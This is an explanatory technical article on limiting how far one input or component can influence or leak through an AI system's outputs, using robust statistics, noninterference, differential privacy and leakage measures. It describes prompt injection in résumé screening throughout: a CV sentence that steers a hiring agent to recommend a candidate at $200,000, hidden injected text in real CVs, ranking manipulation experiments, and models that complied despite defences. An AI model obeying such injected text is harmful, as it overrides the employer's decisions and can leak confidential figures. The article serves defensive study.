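# Limiting how much one input or component can influence an AI system's decisions

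## What it means to limit influence and leakage

Limits on influence and leakage are guarantees about how much a system's output depends on one chosen part of the system or its input. An influence limit caps how much that part can change the output, and a leakage limit caps how much the output can reveal about that part. Statisticians worked with bounds of this kind long before anyone applied them to AI. Suppose ten interviewers score a candidate 61, 64, 66, 68, 70, 72, 73, 75, 78 and 83. The mean is 71, and so is the median, which lies halfway between the fifth and sixth scores. If one interviewer changes the 61 to 10,061, the mean jumps to 1,071, and a larger false score would raise it further. The median rises only to 72.5, and it would stay between 69 and 72.5 if any one of the original scores were changed to any value.

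Peter Huber and Frank Hampel, who built up the field of robust statistics from the 1960s, gave this contrast an exact form. Hampel's influence function describes what happens to an estimate T when a small fraction t of the data distribution F moves to a single point x:

IF(x) = limit, as t goes to 0, of [T((1 − t)F + tδₓ) − T(F)] / t

Here δₓ is the distribution that puts all its weight on x. For the mean, the influence function equals x minus the mean, so its size grows without limit as x moves away from the mean. For the median, it has one fixed positive value for every x above the median and the negative of that value for every x below. An estimate has bounded influence when the size of this function never exceeds some finite limit. The breakdown point, a cruder measure, is the share of the data that an adversary must falsify to move the estimate arbitrarily far. A single false score can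 do this to a mean, however many scores it averages. The median of ten scores withstands four false scores but not five, so its breakdown point is 50%. This is the highest possible, because no method can tell false data from true when more than half the data is false.

Huber's own estimator is a compromise in which each score pulls on the estimate in proportion to its distance from it, but only up to a cap. With a cap of 10 points, the estimate for the ten honest scores is 70.8, and the false score moves it to 73.2. The cap also reduces the pull of the honest 83, which lies more than 10 points above the estimate. Many of the mechanisms for AI systems likewise cap what one part can contribute and lose some accuracy in exchange.

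### From a text to a decision

A language model's output is drawn at random, so limits on what influences it apply to probabilities. The model takes a context, which is all the text currently supplied to it, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). It looks up a vector for each token and passes the vectors through its layers to produce a hidden state, a long list of numbers, at the last position. From the hidden state it computes a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ), which make up the next-token distribution. A program draws a token from this distribution, appends the token to the context and runs the model again.

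Suppose only two tokens matter, ADVANCE with a logit of 1 and REJECT with a logit of 3. ADVANCE then has a probability of 12%. If a sentence in the context adds 4 to the logit of ADVANCE, that probability rises to 88%. This change in the output distribution is the sentence's influence. The sentence is the protected part, meaning the part whose influence someone wants to limit.

An agent is a program that connects such a model to tools. It scans the model's text for tool calls, such as requests to send an e-mail or update a record, written in an agreed format. It carries them out and adds the results to the context for the next round.

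*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hiring agent whose employer has told it to advance only candidates with at least five years of professional experience in Python and machine learning. The applicant's CV lists two years of JavaScript, some Python and a bachelor's degree, and includes a sentence telling the agent to recommend this candidate regardless of the criteria, at a salary of $200,000. The agent does so. This is a prompt injection, which is text in untrusted content that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. The model receives the criteria and the CV as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in the computation forces it to treat the applicant's sentences only as evidence. Štorek and colleagues point out that a summary or tool result can also carry the injection's effect into later steps, after the CV itself has dropped out of the context.

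In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ and found hidden injected text in about 1% of them, such as text too small to read or in the same colour as the background. *ResumeShield* (2026) connects this concealment with the setting, because the applicant controls the whole document but a person may open it too. More than 90% of the injections that Zhang and colleagues found contained no instructions, only hidden lists of skills or invented experience meant to improve a keyword match. A filter that looks for commands would miss most of these, but a limit on the CV's influence would apply whatever its text contained.

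Adding one sentence to a CV can change how a model ranks it. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which two older models ranked ten CVs of equal quality for an IT support job. When "This is an exceptionally well-qualified candidate" was added to one CV, it rose by an average of 4.2 places on DeepSeek-V3.2 but only 0.6 on GPT-4o-mini. A direct instruction to rate the candidate above all others raised the CV by 4.1 places on DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.4 on GPT-4o-mini. The gains on DeepSeek-V3.2 shrank towards zero once about 80% of the applicants used the same technique, so the influence of one CV also depends on what the other nine contain.

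Newer models can still be influenced by instructions placed in their input. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four open-weight models on CVs containing such instructions, and three frequently complied when the prompt offered no protection. The researchers then warned the models that the CV was only data and replaced its spaces with a marker character. Their headline figure is a drop in compliance from about 96% to below 6%, but one model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, kept complying despite this defence. They also did not test attackers who adapt to the defence. Their percentages cover only the attacks they tried, whereas a formal limit has to hold for every CV an applicant could write.

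### Integrity and confidentiality

The injected salary is a failure of integrity because untrusted text influenced a decision that belonged to the employer. The same agent can also fail at confidentiality if its context includes the highest salary the employer would pay and it reveals that figure in an e-mail to the applicant.

Both requirements limit the dependence of an output on a protected part, and one comparison serves for both. Keep the rest of the context, r, as it is, swap the protected part a for some alternative a′, and compare the probability of each output y in the two cases:

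P(y | r, a) against P(y | r, a′)

For integrity, a is the CV and y is the recommendation. For confidentiality, a is the salary ceiling and y is the e-mail. If the two distributions of y are close for every permitted swap of a, the CV cannot influence the recommendation much, and the e-mail cannot reveal much about the salary ceiling.

The integrity and confidentiality cases differ in who chooses the input and who reads the output. In the integrity case, the adversary writes the protected part. The applicant can try out wordings on a copy of the model and needs only one that works, so good behaviour on ordinary CVs provides little assurance. In the confidentiality case, the employer has set the protected part and the adversary reads the output. The applicant can write back, rephrase questions and combine small hints from any detail of the text. If the agent opened its e-mails with "Dear" when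 the ceiling was low and "Hello" when it was high, the greeting would reveal whether the ceiling was low or high, even though no decision would be any worse.

Influence can also be large when there is no leakage, because influence depends on what would happen if the protected part were different, while leakage depends on what the observer did not already know. Suppose every applicant pastes in the same injected sentence and the agent always obeys it. The sentence determines each recommendation, but an observer who sees a recommendation learns nothing about the sentence, because it never varies.

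A hostile applicant may combine influence and leakage by submitting a CV that asks the agent to state the salary ceiling in its e-mail. The applicant writes part of the input and also reads the output, so a limit on leaking the ceiling gives little protection unless it holds for hostile CVs.

Whether a request counts as an attack depends on who makes it as well as on its wording. Roy and colleagues observe that a request to waive a mandatory qualification is a violation when it comes from an ordinary recruiter but a valid exception when it comes from an authorised administrator. Anyone setting an integrity limit therefore has to define the protected part by its source.

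### Noninterference, the zero case

The strictest limit allows no influence at all. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines this limit for computers that several people share. In its model, users issue commands that change the machine's state, and an output function determines what each user sees. A group of users G does not interfere with another user u if, for every possible sequence of commands, removing G's commands leaves the output u sees afterward unchanged. SRI, the research institute where Goguen and Meseguer worked, gives the same condition in terms of two security domains: no action in one may influence later outputs visible in the other.

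Goguen and Meseguer illustrate the definition with a file. If the commands to create, write, modify and delete the file do not interfere with u, then no use of those commands can change what u reads from it. If the file did not exist at the start, u will still get the response that it does not exist, even after someone has created it.

For a language model, the condition becomes an equality: P(y | r, a) = P(y | r, a′) for every output y, every surrounding context r and every pair of alternatives a and a′. If this applied to a whole CV, the hiring agent would be useless, because it would have to treat all applicants alike. Qualifications should affect the result, as they did when Roy and colleagues tested the model MiniMax-M3. Removing three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV lowered the mean score from 72.0 to 59.5, and adding three preferred qualifications raised it to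 81.2. The same model shortlisted every version when asked for a plain yes or no, so the size of an influence also depends on which output is measured. The employer wants the agent to consider the honest lines and ignore the injected sentence, but the same person wrote both and no reliable mark separates them.

Other parts of the input, such as the order of the CVs, should have no influence at all. Yet when comparing two CVs, all four models picked the stronger one more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually picked the weaker CV when it came second.

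### Why a transformer cannot meet it

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and exact noninterference is unattainable for text in a transformer's context. In the standard design, each position takes a weighted average of vectors from itself and all earlier positions. A softmax computes the weights using exponentials, which are never zero, so every earlier token receives some positive weight.

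*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that the effects of two different texts almost never cancel out exactly. For a transformer with smooth components, the squared distance between two prompts' hidden states at the last token is a real-analytic function of the model's parameters. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that a random draw has probability zero of landing in. The proof rules out the first case by constructing one setting of the parameters that gives the two prompts different hidden states. It then shows that gradient descent, with step sizes between 0 and 1, cannot move a random starting point onto the set where the distance is zero. Different prompts therefore give different hidden states with probability one, both before and after training. In billions of comparisons on six models, no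 two different prompts gave the same hidden state.

The theorem does not cover quantization, the rounding of a model's numbers to save memory, and anyone can force a collision by giving two tokens the same vector. It applies to hidden states, so two CVs may still lead to the same final word. It also does not address how large a difference is. A stray comma in a CV may shift the probabilities only in the ninth decimal place, which would not matter to an employer but still violates noninterference.

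Štorek and colleagues conclude that noninterference is too strong a target for agents built on language models. An analysis that allows no influence at all must treat nearly everything after the agent reads the CV as contaminated, so the agent can do very little. Goguen and Meseguer had a similar complaint about the information-flow analyses of their time, which traced every potential flow and so had to examine many cases that could never occur.

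One option is a quantitative limit, which allows some influence but bounds its size. The other is to put the barrier outside the model. If the call that writes the e-mail never receives the salary ceiling, or anything derived from it, the e-mail cannot depend on the ceiling, however the model works inside. The system does have to read the CV, but it can restrict what it passes on. One call can read the CV and return only the years of Python experience as a number, which ordinary code then compares with five. An applicant can still lie, or trick the model into returning nine, but the CV cannot set a salary because the call's output has no field for one.

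### The order of the work

Goguen and Meseguer proposed four stages: find out what a community needs, express those needs as a formal requirement, model the system, and verify that the model satisfies the requirement. They noted that only verification is purely mathematical. Work on an AI system follows similar stages.

Limiting influence or leakage starts with choosing a measure. For the hiring agent, the employer must decide whether to protect the whole CV or one passage of it, which alternative texts to compare, and whether to measure changes in the score, the recommendation or the full e-mail. The employer then sets the size of the limit. It might decide that no rewriting of a CV may raise the chance of a recommendation from 10% to more than 20%, even though the same cap limits how much a truthful account of ten years' experience can help. Finally, a mechanism has to enforce the limit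 by construction for every input the guarantee covers.

The next step is to account for total influence and leakage across actions, because agents act many times. A bound on what one e-mail reveals about the salary ceiling does not by itself bound what twenty reveal, and an applicant who may submit twenty CVs has twenty chances to steer the result. The last step is to test the running system, because a proof covers a description of the system, which the program may not match. Goguen and Meseguer called for a separate check that the code satisfies the design.

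## Choosing what to protect and how to measure it

A limit on influence or leakage has a definite meaning only once it specifies which inputs to compare and how to measure the difference between their outputs. Adjacency defines which two inputs count as differing only in the protected part, and it matters as much as the limit's numerical value. For example, differential privacy (DP) guarantees that swapping one input for an adjacent one multiplies the probability of any set of outputs by at most e^ε. An ε of 0.1 allows an increase of about 11%, and an ε of 1 allows a factor of about 2.7. The same ε protects far more when adjacent inputs may differ in a person's entire correspondence than when they may differ in only one word.

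### From one token to one person

The narrowest common rule counts two texts as adjacent if they differ in a single token. *DP-Forward* (2023), which adds noise while the model processes a text, offers this kind of guarantee and notes that one token, such as a yes or a no, can be crucial. But an applicant who injects a sentence changes perhaps 20 tokens. In *STAMP* (2026), which randomises each token independently, the exponent for the whole text is the sum of the exponents for the tokens, each multiplied by the distance between the old token and the new one. If each of the 20 tokens contributes 0.5, the total is 10, and the probability of an output may change by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000.

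A passage-level rule lets a whole passage change at once, whatever its length. *DP-Fusion* (2025) bounds the influence that marked tokens in the context can have on the generated text. The marked tokens can be private data or text retrieved from an untrustworthy source. In the second case, the bound also limits prompt injection. A passage-level rule suits the hiring agent because the employer can mark everything that came from the applicant.

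For training data, the usual rule is that adjacent datasets differ in one training example. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating synthetic data, observes that most papers on private synthetic text never discuss the unit of privacy, which suggests that they protect single examples. An example is any sequence of tokens that the training program treats as one item. The program caps the effect of each example separately, so the way it cuts and packs text largely determines what the guarantee protects. If it cuts a ten-page reference letter into ten one-page examples, the stated ε applies to each page rather than to the whole letter. Halving the sequence length may halve the amount of text that each guarantee covers without changing ε.

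A user-level rule treats two datasets as adjacent if they differ only in the records one user contributed. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) argues for this rule because users contribute different numbers of records, and only a user-level rule gives them all the same guarantee. One method it tests, group privacy, starts from a guarantee for single records and multiplies ε by the number of records a person has. If ε is 0.2 per e-mail, an applicant who wrote one e-mail has an ε of 0.2, but a recruiter who wrote 40 has the much weaker guarantee of ε = 8, which allows the recruiter's e-mails to change the probability of an output by a factor of almost 3,000.

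Other rules define what to protect by content instead of by author. *User-Entity Differential Privacy in Learning Natural Language Models* (2022) describes element-level DP, which hides whether a user's data contains a certain kind of item, for example, whether the user has ever sent a curse word. *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (2022) discusses selective DP, under which two datasets are adjacent if they differ only in a sensitive message.

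The rule must also specify whether the protected part may be removed or only replaced. Replacing one injected line with another is equivalent to deleting the first and adding the second, so a guarantee of ε for deletion and addition gives only 2ε for replacement. The guarantees of two systems that are both described as having an ε of 1 may therefore differ by a factor of two.

### A correlated word outside the protected part

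Suppose the hiring agent's context contains the line "Salary ceiling: $120,000", which the employer has marked as protected. It also contains an unmarked note in which a manager wrote, "We can go 20% above the advertised $100,000." The agent works out the ceiling from the note and e-mails it to the applicant. The protected line has no influence on the e-mail, because changing the figure in that line would leave the e-mail unchanged, but the applicant still learns the ceiling.

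The guarantee holds in this case because it keeps the rest of the context fixed while the protected line changes. This ignores the fact that the ceiling and the note change together in the real world. Even one related word left in the context can be enough. If someone hides a candidate's name but leaves "she" in the next sentence, the output can still reveal the candidate's sex.

*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) concludes that withholding any fixed unit of text cannot guarantee privacy. People share information through text, so one person's secret often appears in messages that others wrote, and even a user-level guarantee can fail to hide it. The exception is a secret that appears only in the user's own text, as may be the case with a search history. Otherwise, the employer has to find the other passages that contain the secret and protect them too, which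 leaves the agent less text that it can use freely.

Integrity limits have the same gap. If an applicant puts one instruction in the CV and another in the cover letter, a limit on the CV alone doesn't restrict the letter's influence.

### Limits on a change in probability

Once the employer has chosen the adjacency, each pair of adjacent inputs gives two output distributions, P and Q. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set S of outputs:

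TV(P, Q) = max over S of |P(S) − Q(S)| = ½ Σ_y |P(y) − Q(y)|

If TV is at most 0.1 for every adjacent pair, no permitted rewriting can change the probability of any event by more than 10 percentage points. This also limits leakage, because an observer who initially considers two adjacent inputs equally likely and then sees one output can identify the right input with probability at most (1 + TV)/2, or 55%.

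Differential privacy limits the ratio instead. A system satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every adjacent pair in either order and every set S,

P(S) ≤ e^ε Q(S) + δ

When δ is zero, no output can change an observer's odds between two adjacent inputs by more than a factor of e^ε, whatever else the observer knows. An observer who starts at even odds can reach at most 73% confidence if ε is 1, and 95% if ε is 3. A positive δ allows some slack for outputs that change the odds by more than e^ε, even by an infinite factor. A total-variation limit of 0.1 is the same guarantee as (0, 0.1)-DP.

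Suppose the chance of "advance" is 10% without the CV's injected line. A total variation limit of 0.1 lets the line raise that chance to at most 20%. An ε of 1 lets the line multiply it by at most e, to 27%. An ε of 3 allows a factor of 20.1, which would put the chance above 100%, so the limit on "reject" is the one that matters. The line can divide the 90% chance of "reject" by at most 20.1, which leaves 4.5%, so the chance of "advance" can reach 95.5%.

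The two kinds of limit behave very differently when the starting chance changes. The next table shows the highest probability each limit allows for an action, with δ set to zero for the two DP limits.

| Chance without the injected line | TV of 0.1 | ε of 1 | ε of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 10% | 2.7 in a million | 20 in a million |
| 1% | 11% | 2.7% | 20% |
| 10% | 20% | 27% | 95.5% |
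| 50% | 60% | 82% | 97.5% |

For a decision between two common outcomes, total variation is easier to interpret and stays meaningful whatever the starting probability. For a rare and harmful action, such as sending the applicant files to an outside address, total variation is almost useless because it lets the probability rise from one in a million to one in ten, whereas even an ε of 3 keeps the action very rare.

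A DP guarantee also limits total variation. When δ = 0, the limit is (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is 0.46 for ε = 1 and 0.91 for ε = 3. But a limit on total variation doesn't imply any finite ε unless δ is at least as large as that limit. For example, if a program publishes one record chosen at random from a thousand, changing one record gives a total variation of 0.001, yet every run reveals someone's entire record.

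Rényi divergence is a family of measures that lies between an average and a worst case. For an order α above 1,

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) × ln Σ_y P(y)^α Q(y)^(1−α)

The formula averages a power of the ratio P(y)/Q(y), and a higher order gives more weight to outputs where the ratio is large. As α approaches 1, the result approaches the average logarithm of the ratio under P, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. As α goes to infinity, it approaches the largest logarithm of the ratio, which ε limits when δ is zero. If the injected line raises the chance of "advance" from 10% to 20%, the divergence is 0.04 at order 1, 0.11 at order 2, 0.51 at order 10 and 0.69 at infinity. A bound at a finite order therefore makes large changes in probability rare, but an adversary could still cause one.

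Engineers use it mainly because bounds at one order add up over successive steps. At the end they convert the total. A bound of ρ at order α gives (ε, δ)-DP for any chosen δ, with

ε = ρ + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1)

With ρ = 0.5, α = 10 and δ = 0.00001, the conversion gives ε = 1.78. This is less precise than using the Rényi bound directly. The Rényi bound lets a 10% chance rise to just under 20%, while an ε of 1.78 would allow 59%.

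### Average bits and the chance of a correct guess

Mutual information treats the protected part as a random variable X with known probabilities and measures how much the output Y reduces uncertainty about it:

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x) P(y | x) log₂ [P(y | x) / P(y)]

The result is a number of bits, averaged over the values of X and the outputs. Averaging over X makes mutual information a poor limit on influence. Suppose 1% of an employer's applicants, about the share that Zhang and colleagues found, insert a hostile line, and the line decides the outcome every time. Because so few applicants insert it, the mutual information between its presence and the decision is still at most 0.08 bits.

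In *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, Smith (2009) showed with two short programs that mutual information can also misjudge leakage. Both programs take a secret number of 8k bits, with every value equally likely, so the secret has 64 bits when k = 8.

- The all-or-nothing program checks the last three bits. If they are all zero, it outputs the whole secret, and otherwise it outputs the number 1.
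- The fixed-slice program always outputs the last k + 1 bits, here nine, and nothing else.

The all-or-nothing program reveals the whole secret an eighth of the time, so an adversary who sees its output can guess the secret with a probability of slightly more than 1/8. The fixed-slice program leaves 55 bits unknown, so a guess succeeds with a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁵ (about 1 in 36 quadrillion). For a program without randomness, mutual information equals the entropy (average information content) of the output, which is k + 0.169 bits for the all-or-nothing program and k + 1 for the fixed-slice program. With k = 8, the figures are 8.169 and 9, so the all-or-nothing program scores slightly lower even though its secret is far easier to guess.

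Smith proposed measuring the threat directly. The vulnerability of a secret is the probability of the adversary's best single guess. Before any output, this is the largest P(x). Afterwards, averaged over outputs, it is Σ_y max_x P(x) P(y | x). Min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the ratio:

min-entropy leakage = log₂ [vulnerability after / vulnerability before]

A leakage of three bits means an adversary is eight times as likely to guess the secret in one try. By this measure, the all-or-nothing program leaks about 61 bits and the fixed-slice program leaks nine. The guarantee concerns an adversary who makes one guess at the whole secret, and it averages over outputs. It also depends on the secret's starting probabilities, so the employer has to know them.

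A single number still cannot describe every threat, as Smith showed with a third program. It always outputs all but the last three bits of the secret, and its min-entropy leakage is also about 61 bits. If the adversary can guess eight times, this program is worse than the all-or-nothing one, because eight guesses cover every possible value of the missing bits. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the all-or-nothing program may be worse, because the adversary can tell when it has revealed the secret and guess only then.

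### Maximal leakage and the capacity theorem

An applicant may care less about the exact salary ceiling than about whether it exceeds $100,000, and the employer cannot list every such question beforehand. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, defined maximal leakage to cover all of them. It is the largest growth, in bits, of an adversary's chance of correctly guessing any discrete fact that depends on X, including facts with some randomness of their own. When X and Y have finitely many values, there is a simple formula:

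maximal leakage = log₂ Σ_y max_x P(y | x)

For each output, one takes the highest probability that any possible value of the secret gives it, then adds up these probabilities across all outputs. The secret's own probabilities don't affect the result, except that values with zero probability are excluded. Issa and colleagues proved that the result stays the same if the adversary chooses the question after seeing the output, gets several guesses or needs only an approximate answer. They also proved that it is never smaller than mutual information.

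Maximal leakage equals the min-entropy capacity, which is the largest min-entropy leakage over all starting probabilities. In *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012) extended the idea from guesses to rewards. Their gain function g(w, x) assigns a value between 0 and 1 to taking action w when the secret is x. It can give partial credit for a close guess, or full credit for guessing any one of many passwords. Their central result, which later papers call the "miracle theorem", is that leakage never exceeds the min-entropy capacity, whatever the gain function and starting probabilities.

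The proof takes one line. Write π(x) for the starting probability of x. The adversary's best expected gain after seeing the output is on the left, and the last factor on the right is the best expected gain beforehand:

Σ_y max_w Σ_x π(x) P(y | x) g(w, x) ≤ [Σ_y max_x P(y | x)] × [max_w Σ_x π(x) g(w, x)]

The step replaces each P(y | x) with its largest value over x and moves that value outside the sum. This cannot lower the total, because no gain is negative.

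A medical example in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) shows why the theorem matters. A cancer test gives a positive result for 90% of people with the disease and 7% of people without it. If one person in 125 has cancer, "no cancer" is the best guess after either result, so the min-entropy leakage is zero. The highest probability of a positive result is 0.90, for people with cancer, and the highest probability of a negative result is 0.93, for people without it. These add up to 1.83, so the test can multiply some adversary's expected gain by 1.83. One such adversary values a correct guess of "cancer" 124 times as highly as a correct guess of "no cancer".

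The theorem also gives limits that can be calculated without knowing anything about the model. Each of the highest probabilities is at most 1, so their sum is at most the number of possible outputs. If the agent can give only two possible recommendations, its recommendation leaks at most one bit about the salary ceiling, however the agent chooses between them.

The theorem bounds a ratio, which can hide the size of the harm. The 2014 paper describes a hypothetical program that reveals one random user's password from a list of 1,000, each of ten bits. The chance of guessing the entire list rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still negligible. The chance of naming at least one user's password rises from about one in a thousand to certainty. Both are leaks of ten bits, so the paper suggests, as a rough rule, that a leak matters only if the ratio and the difference between the chances before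 and after it are both large.

Penalties for wrong guesses can also break the bound. Suppose an adversary gains 1 from a correct guess, loses 9 from a wrong one and may decline to guess. Before seeing the output, the adversary declines, so its expected gain is zero. If the output makes one guess 95% certain, the expected gain rises to 0.5, and no finite factor can multiply zero to give 0.5.

An average over outputs can hide rare disclosures. If the ceiling is either low or high, and one e-mail in 1,000 states which, the sum of the highest probabilities is 1.001 and the capacity is 0.0014 bits. But the applicants who receive that e-mail learn the answer for certain. Issa and colleagues accept this by assuming that the designer tolerates disclosures of very low probability. They contrast their measure with local DP, a version of DP that treats every two inputs as adjacent and uses the worst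 output instead of the average. With δ at zero, that e-mail would violate local DP for any finite ε.

Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, proved that the formula for maximal leakage also gives the exact worst-case leakage about any other secret that affects the output only through X. So if the ceiling depends on the company's profits, limiting leakage from the ceiling also limits what the e-mail reveals about profits through the ceiling. This limit does not cover what the e-mail reveals about profits through the manager's note. It also applies to only one output.

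### Matching the measure to the purpose

Some guarantees limit both leakage and influence. If every two values of the protected part are adjacent, ε-DP limits maximal leakage to ε/ln 2, or about 1.44ε bits. A maximal leakage of ℓ bits limits total variation to 2^ℓ − 1. At one bit this limit has no effect, because it equals 1 and total variation can never exceed 1. A yes-or-no recommendation may therefore leak very little about the ceiling even when an injected line completely controls the recommendation.

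*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) uses a single cap for both purposes when combining several models. For any set of outputs, the probability that the combined system produces one of them may be at most R times the average probability under a chosen number of the safest models. With R = 7, an unsafe output that those models produce on average once in a million times can appear at most seven times in a million. The same cap limits the hidden information in a response to log₂(R + 1) bits, which is three bits when R = 7. The cap is one-sided because the system may always decline to answer.

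Probability-based measures are not very informative for a program that always returns the same score for the same input. Changing the input either changes the score or doesn't, so total variation is 0 or 1 and ε is 0 or infinite. The employer can instead limit the size of the change with a Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change, or ask for a certificate, a proof that the final decision stays the same.

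The table assumes that total variation, DP and Rényi limits apply to every adjacent pair.

| Purpose | Measure | What it promises | Average or worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop an attacker from swaying a common decision | Total variation | No event's chance moves by more than a fixed number of percentage points | Worst case over inputs and events |
| Stop an attacker from triggering a rare, harmful action | (ε, δ)-DP with a very small δ | The action's chance grows by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ | Worst case over inputs and events |
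| Hide one record from observers with unknown background knowledge | (ε, δ)-DP with a very small δ | Outputs barely change the odds between adjacent inputs, apart from the slack δ | Worst case over inputs; over single outputs only if δ = 0 |
| Hide a secret whose starting probabilities are known | Min-entropy leakage | The chance of guessing the whole secret in one try grows by a limited factor | Average over outputs, for one set of starting probabilities |
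| Hide a secret from an attacker with unknown aims | Maximal leakage | No non-negative gain grows by more than a limited factor | Worst case over aims and starting probabilities, average over outputs |
| Count influence or leakage over time | Rényi divergence, converted to (ε, δ)-DP at the end | Large changes in probability are rare | Worst case over inputs, weighted average over outputs |
| Describe typical information flow when nobody is attacking | Mutual information | Outputs reveal a limited number of bits on average | Average over inputs and outputs |

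## Deciding how tight the limit can be

A limit on influence or leakage must reduce accuracy when the task needs the protected part, and simple arithmetic gives the minimum loss. Suppose the hiring agent has to assign each applicant to one of 16 equally likely teams, and only the CV shows which team is right. If the CV may have no influence, the agent can only guess and will be right 6.25% of the time. A looser limit allows higher accuracy, up to a maximum that no model or mechanism can exceed.

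### Accuracy ceilings

Let N be the number of equally likely answers. Someone who has not seen the output guesses correctly with probability 1/N. If the min-entropy leakage is at most b bits, seeing the output multiplies that probability by at most 2^b, so

accuracy ≤ 2^b / N

With N = 16 and b = 2, the ceiling is 4/16, or 25%. The agent can reach it by dividing the teams into four groups of four and naming the group that contains the right team. A reader who then picks a team from that group is right one time in four.

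The ceiling under pure DP (δ = 0) takes a few more steps. Let p(i | j) be the probability that the reader settles on answer i when the right answer is j. The reader works only from the output, so these probabilities obey the same ε limit as the output does. If every two CVs count as adjacent, then for each answer i and every other answer j,

p(i | i) ≤ e^ε p(i | j)

Now add these inequalities over all pairs of different answers. If A is the average accuracy, the left side adds up to N(N − 1)A. The right side is e^ε times the total probability of wrong answers, which is N(1 − A). Dividing both sides by N leaves (N − 1)A ≤ e^ε(1 − A), and therefore

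A ≤ e^ε / (e^ε + N − 1)

With N = 16, accuracy can be at most 15% when ε is 1 and at most 57% when ε is 3. A program reaches this maximum if it names the right team with that probability and otherwise picks one of the other 15 at random.

A positive δ raises the numerator to e^ε + (N − 1)δ. A total-variation limit of τ is the same as (0, τ)-DP, so setting ε = 0 and δ = τ gives a ceiling of (1 + (N − 1)τ)/N.

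| Limit | 2 possible answers | 16 possible answers | 1,000 possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation of 0.1 | 55% | 16% | 10% |
| Min-entropy leakage of 2 bits | 100% | 25% | 0.4% |
| ε of 1 | 73% | 15% | 0.3% |
| ε of 3 | 95% | 57% | 2% |
| ε of 5 | 99% | 91% | 13% |
| ε of 8 | 99.97% | 99.5% | 75% |

An ε of 3 leaves room for a good yes-or-no decision but makes it almost impossible to pick one item from a thousand.

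N is the number of answers still possible after the agent has read the unprotected context. If an unprotected test result narrows the 16 teams to four, the ceiling rises to 48% for an ε of 1 and 87% for an ε of 3. When the answers are not equally likely, the accuracy of the best guess without the output replaces 1/N in the leakage formula. If 40% of applicants belong in one team, one bit of leakage allows up to 80% accuracy.

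How tight the limit is also depends on the adjacency rule. If turning one team's typical CV into another's takes 20 token changes, an ε of 0.5 per token adds up to 10, which allows 99.9% accuracy.

### When the limit costs little or nothing

The strictest limit on an input does no harm if the right output depends only on the rest of the context. For example, an interview invitation needs the applicant's name, a date and a place, but not the salary ceiling, so withholding the ceiling doesn't make the invitation worse.

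More generally, withholding the protected part satisfies every limit on its influence. A limit therefore never has to lower accuracy by more than the difference between the best accuracy with the protected part and the best without it. The employer can estimate this difference by running the agent on the same cases twice, once with the protected part and once with a blank in its place. If the agent handles 97% of e-mails correctly with the salary ceiling and 96% without it, even a limit of zero lowers accuracy by only about one percentage point on those cases.

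Some tasks need one fact from the protected part but not the rest. If an applicant asks whether $130,000 is possible, a truthful yes or no reveals whether the ceiling is at least that high. Any mechanism that answers reliably must reveal that fact, but it can still hide the exact figure.

A limit also reduces usefulness less when the trusted user and the observer it guards against read different outputs. For example, the employer might read an internal memo while the applicant reads only the e-mail. The limit then applies only to the e-mail, so the memo can state the salary ceiling exactly, and only the e-mail can become less useful.

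One message can reveal different amounts to two readers if they know different things. Suppose the agent and a recruiter share a secret random number from 0 to 15. The agent adds it to the team's number, subtracts 16 if the sum is above 15, and sends the result. The recruiter can reverse these steps and identify the right team every time. To anyone without the secret number, all 16 messages are equally likely whichever team is right, so the message reveals nothing about the team.

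### Information censorship

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) is an early proposal to limit what a language model's answers reveal about the harmful knowledge it already holds. The paper describes an adversary who asks a series of innocent-looking questions and pieces the answers together, so a filter that judges each answer separately may find nothing to block.

For a harmful question, let H be the set of harmful answers. The adversary gives each answer a a probability p(a) beforehand and p(a | h) after receiving the replies h. Glukhov and colleagues define the leakage as

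Σ over a in H of p(a | h) ln [p(a | h) / p(a)]

and average it over the replies the model might give. If an adversary's belief in the only harmful answer rises from 10% to 90%, the leakage is 1.98 nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% gives only 0.02 nats, although both beliefs grow ninefold. Mutual information would sum over every possible answer, but this measure omits the harmless ones because a developer has no reason to stop an adversary from becoming confident in them.

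The information censorship criterion requires average leakage to stay below a cap, c, for every adversary in a stated class and every choice of k questions. The paper writes this cap as ε, but it is an amount of information, not the ε of differential privacy.

To meet the criterion for one question, Glukhov and colleagues use randomised response. The program passes on the model's reply with probability t and otherwise returns a safe string, such as an empty one. If L is the largest average leakage that any question can cause without censorship, the program sets

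t = c / L, or t = 1 if c is larger than L

The safe string leaks nothing and the system sends the real reply with probability t, so the average leakage is at most tL, which is no more than c. With L = 2 nats and c = 0.5 nats, t is 25%. If safe strings are useless to honest users, the system's expected usefulness falls to 25% of its former value.

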